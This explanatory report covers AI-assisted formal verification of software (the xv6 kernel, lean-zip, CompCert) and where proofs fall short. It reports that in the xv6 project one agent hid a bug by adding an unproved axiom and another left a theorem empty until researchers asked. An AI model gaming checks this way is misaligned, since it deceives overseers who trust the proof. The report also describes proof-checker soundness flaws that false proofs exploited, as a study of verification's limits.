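Unlike a library, which runs from start to finish on the input it gets, an operating system kernel has to handle several processor cores at once, interruptions at any moment and sudden loss of power. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a kernel called xv6 with the help of Claude Code agents. Both work at MIT, and Zeldovich also co-wrote the 123-library study. Xv6 is a small Unix-like system used for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It has a file system,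 runs on multiple cores, and was not designed to be verified.

The proof covers the compiled kernel and the contents of its disk, so users do not have to trust the compiler. The theorem describes what a person at the console can see. If the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world", apart from a list of permitted errors such as running out of memory. This must hold for every way eight cores can interleave their work. If the user saves a word to a file and the power fails afterward, the file must still contain that word when the system restarts. A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, where it may print anything but cannot damage the kernel.

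To prove this without considering every possible interleaving, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a framework based on concurrent separation logic. In this logic, each piece of code owns certain memory and registers, which no other code may access while it owns them. The proof can then deal with one function, core or device at a time. This modularity should keep proof effort from growing with the square of the code's size.

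The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. It found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official formal description of RISC-V, which the proof assumes is correct.

The theorem doesn't guarantee two important properties: that the system responds, and that one program can't learn another's secrets. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it. (Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond.) The theorem also assumes a particular model of how cores share memory, so it doesn't cover a processor that reorders memory operations more freely than the model allows.

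### What the agents could not do alone

The agents handled long, tedious arguments about individual instructions well. They were much weaker at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich did much of that work themselves. The two researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

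A proof checker cannot catch two of the mistakes the agents made. In one case, an agent hid a bug by adding an axiom, which is a statement the checker accepts without proof. If an axiom is false, the checker may accept a false theorem. In the other case, an agent left a theorem empty until the researchers asked about it. An empty theorem is easy to prove because it states nothing.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days. The researchers confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's mathematical library. The axiom check works just as well for software. But no library contains an agreed statement of what a kernel should do, so somebody has to read the theorem carefully.

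The Fermat agents also struggled with organization. In early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which. But they were following a published proof, and xv6 had none, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply the outline. Proofs for the harder harnesses that Lim and colleagues propose depend on finding good invariants at the right level of abstraction, which is where the xv6 agents needed the most help.

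### Comparing xv6 with seL4

If both researchers worked full-time for all 102 days, the xv6 work took about 0.56 person-years, or 12,000 lines per person-year. The published figures for seL4 imply 340 to 770 lines per person-year, so the xv6 work was roughly 15 to 35 times faster. That already exceeds the three-to-tenfold speed-up the essay on cyber resilience had expected. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agents, and it compares new work with a project whose team had to invent many of its methods.

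The xv6 proof is also much longer relative to its program than seL4's first correctness proof, with about 240 lines for each line of code compared with about 24. This is partly because the xv6 proof works with individual machine instructions and even the steps within them, while seL4's first proof dealt with C code. Proof length matters less when an AI writes the proof and a computer checks it.

The xv6 and seL4 projects also proved different things, which illustrates a complaint Keles (2026) makes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people mean different things when they call software formally verified. The xv6 proof covers multiple cores, a file system and recovery from power failures, none of which seL4's proofs covered as of March 2026. But seL4 has proofs of confidentiality and availability, which xv6 lacks, and its developers built it for use in real systems. An engineer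 who wanted to keep a hostile program from reading another program's data would still choose seL4.

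## What can attackers still do when software has been verified?

A verified program still depends on code that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude, working as an AI agent, attacked both kinds of code. The target was lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that they would not lead Claude to treat the code as flawless and give up.

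Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modeled on past zlib flaws. In 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other flaws. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to allocate memory. A size calculation there could wrap around, as in the 8-bit buffer example. The other was a denial of service flaw in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It did not check a size before reserving memory, so an attacker could crash the program.

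The unverified archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. Lean is a memory-safe language, which probably explains much of the lack of memory errors, though the experiment cannot separate the language's effect from that of the proofs. But both flaws were outside what the proofs covered, so an attacker should look for flaws there.

### Specifications that leave something out

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that for any data x smaller than a gigabyte,

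decompress(compress(x)) = x

This theorem does not establish complete correctness. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so that no file ever got smaller. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker can send any file. Lean-zip therefore also needs the further proofs it includes about the compression format.

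*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such gaps in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. In one of them, IronFleet, the server recognizes duplicate requests and carries out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and without this protection a bank could make the same payment twice. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property. Someone building a payment service on top of IronFleet could easily have assumed that the protection had been verified.

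Specification errors also occur outside research prototypes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten of them in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because the expectations are informal. Developers can still prove particular properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did for confidentiality. Fonseca and colleagues describe a test in which a tool disables pieces of the program and checks whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require whatever that piece did. The test would also expose an empty theorem like the one in the xv6 project, because the proof would go through no matter which piece was disabled. But it cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers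 left out of both the specification and the program, because there is no code to disable.

### Code around and beneath the proof

Only two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang, and one of the nine also let a client disguise several commands as one, a classic security hole. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

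The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, which are hard to implement, and found none. Most of the 16 bugs they did find came from false assumptions about unverified code, for example that a network never loses messages. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its shim, the layer that connects verified code to the operating system. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. These are small numbers from three prototypes, but they suggest that defenders should test hardest where verified code meets unverified code.

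Compilers show a similar pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, checked in Rocq, that the compiled program behaves like the source code. The project that found 325 bugs in C compilers also tested CompCert, using about six years of processor time. It found six wrong-output bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source code. It also found that the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. It found no bugs in the verified optimization stages, though every other compiler it tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

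According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's guarantee applies only if the source program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined. A buffer overflow is undefined behavior, so the guarantee doesn't cover a program that has one. Engineers can also lose the guarantee by using features the proof doesn't cover. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system that uses CompCert and strictly avoids its unproven extensions.

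ARIA wants to deal with bugs in compilers and runtimes by having proofs cover the compiled program, as those for the 123 libraries and xv6 already do. An overflow like the one in the Lean runtime would have made such a proof fail.

### Proof checkers

A flaw in a proof checker could let someone "prove" anything. Lean's developers fixed two such flaws in one week of July 2026, both in the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That flaw was not very dangerous, because an attacker would have had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect Lean's recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator.

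The second flaw was worse. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. AI had helped to produce it, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid proof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker, as Openwall (2026) reported. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the two checkers had different bugs and that one proof could exploit both. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

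A second checker protects well against accidental errors, because two separately written programs will rarely make the same mistake on the same proof. It protects less well against an attacker who searches for an invalid proof that both accept, and with AI that search takes little effort.

Lean has had problems outside the kernel too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's axioms would have noticed the problem, because the list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

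Flaws in a proof checker don't let an attacker break into a verified server that is already running, because the server doesn't contain the checker. The attacker would have to get a false proof accepted beforehand, which is unlikely if the software comes from a team that wants its proofs to be right. The danger is much greater under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which computers would run strangers' code if it came with a proof, because any stranger could attack the checker directly.

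ARIA proposes verifying the checker itself. One of its example projects would prove that a checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of a precisely defined logic. Researchers have done this for HOL Light, an older proof system with a simpler logic. Their checker, Candle, is proven correct down to its machine code. When ARIA published its call in May 2026, nobody had built a checker for Lean or Rocq that was verified to this standard and ran at practical speed.

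### Hardware and timing

A program can be proven to give the right answer every time and still leak secrets through how long it takes, if its specification covers only the answer. Suppose a server compares an 8-byte secret with a guess one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A correct first byte makes the comparison slightly longer. An attacker who can measure this difference tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second. That takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, while guessing all eight bytes at once could take 256⁸, or about 18 quintillion.

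Programmers can avoid the leak by always comparing all eight bytes, but this works only if the processor takes the same time whatever the bytes are. A leakage contract is a formal statement of what a processor's timing may reveal. *Granite* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that a processor design meets such a contract for part of the RISC-V instruction set. The contract is about 700 lines long and also covers what the instructions do.

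The contract does not have to be part of the trusted base if one proof shows that the processor meets it and another shows that a program keeps its secrets on any processor that meets it. Together, the two proofs show that the program keeps its secrets on that processor. A mistake in the contract would either cause one of the proofs to fail or have no effect on this result.

This is a strong defense against timing attacks, but it covers only the chip's design. The *Granite* proof assumes that its model of the memory system is accurate and that the software that writes out the circuit for manufacturing works correctly. No proof about a design can show that the factory built it faithfully or that the finished chip resists Rowhammer. Most verified software will also run on commercial processors from companies that have published no such proof. ARIA accepts this limit in some of its own targets.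 Its example of a verified server for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, excludes hardware and side channels.

### Attacks that need no software flaw

An attacker who has tricked an employee into revealing a password can log in to a verified SSH server, because the server's specification requires it to open a session for anyone with valid credentials. Similarly, if an administrator misconfigures a verified database and leaves it open to the internet, the software will accept outside connections as configured.

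Such attacks don't count toward the 30–40% of cyberattack costs that ARIA attributes to pure cyber attacks. ARIA cites two 2025 industry reports for that estimate, one by Google Cloud and one by Verizon. Both mainly classify break-ins by how they happened, so they support the estimate only if break-ins through software flaws cost about as much as other break-ins. Both also came out before models like Mythos Preview made exploits cheap to develop, so the share may have risen since.

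From this estimate, ARIA concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It extends an older trend to get a total cost of £10 trillion for 2025. 30–40% of that would be £3–4 trillion, so a trillion leaves some room for error. But the saving depends on how much software people replace. If verified software stopped every pure cyber attack on a quarter of the world's systems, and costs were spread evenly across systems, total costs would fall by 7.5–10%, or by less if the attackers switched to phishing. ARIA responds that defenders who spend less time on software flaws can spend more time on everything else.

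The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This challenges the proposal, since basic precautions are available now and cost much less than proofs. However, those attacks may still have used software flaws. Good practice includes installing patches, so an attack through an old, unpatched flaw counts as preventable even though it is a pure cyber attack.

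The finding also describes attackers who had easier options than looking for new flaws. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, warned that month that AI can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency still gave conventional advice, which was to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

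### Software that nobody replaces

Verified software protects only the people who install it, and few have done so. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, yet most programs still use the unverified OpenSSL. One reason is that programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use miTLS, which offers a different set of functions. Programs compiled with CompCert, a verified compiler, can run more slowly than those compiled with ordinary compilers, because nobody has verified some of the optimizations that ordinary compilers use. Mozilla added verified cryptographic code from the HACL* library to Firefox, but the unfamiliar style of the generated code made adoption harder.

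Carmakers and defense agencies use seL4, and NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024. But Heiser acknowledges that it lacks even device drivers, and that most successful deployments involved either its creators or companies that had hired several graduates of his university. He hopes new operating systems built on seL4, such as his group's LionsOS, will make it easier to adopt.

AI can help replace unverified software, for example by giving a verified library the same functions as the unverified one. It will help less at a water company that hesitates to install even urgent patches because its pumps have to keep running. Banks and governments also depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 with so many variants that one attempt at a formal description covered only 40% of it. A proof about the compiled program could avoid the need for such a description, but somebody would still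 have to work out what the old program is supposed to do.

ARIA proposes leaving the old system in place and putting a verified component in front of it. One of its examples is a controller for a private network that uses WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. The network controller decides which devices may reach which others, and a proof would show that a device loses its access once an administrator revokes it. An attacker on the internet could then not send data to the old pump controller, whatever flaws it has.

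This looks like the most practical route for infrastructure, since the operator adds one component and changes little else. But it doesn't stop attacks over permitted connections. If an engineer's laptop is allowed to connect to the pump controller, an attacker who takes over the laptop can connect too and exploit any flaw in the controller's old code. ARIA's example also assumes that device identities are issued correctly.

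### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, is the best-known criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. It also criticizes a related framework by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make its software fail, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

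His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. This is much less of a problem for software, because a program is made of symbols and a processor is built to follow them exactly. The objection still applies only where the hardware fails to do so, as with Rowhammer and faulty chips.

He also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data a model would need. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, he writes, would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. One commenter, defending the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied that its goal was narrower, such as a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. Verifying an SSH server requires no model of the human body, and the proof can cover every possible input without any measurements. The objection does apply to phishing, which works on people,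 and to misconfiguration, where the system's real starting state differs from the one in the proof.

Dickson's fourth point is that AI will help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until it is too late. The AI-written proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can help with proofs. The claim about models and specifications still partly holds for software, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design much of the xv6 specification themselves. But people can write a specification for a file system, whereas nobody knows how to write one for "harmless DNA".

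Finally, he asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Proof-carrying code solves this for software on a user's own computer, but not for a website or a chatbot, because users can't see what the company's server is running. For those, they have to trust the company or rely on secure hardware that reports which program it is running.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points but argued that engineers should design systems that can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever exists. He said he aims to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, which includes software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak signals, and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. Dickson's point about complexity applies in full to the social mechanisms. Omohundro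 expected a dangerous transition in which older systems remain open to attack.

Another commenter pointed out that a programmer can hope to prove that a program withstands every attack on it, because the proof only has to describe that program. Proving that the program will never harm another system is far harder, because the proof would have to describe everything the program might touch, including undiscovered flaws in other people's software.

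Dickson himself supports verifying code and says it will matter in power plants and water treatment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds dismisses guarantees about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but he also says he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software. He does not see this as a substitute for work on AI safety.
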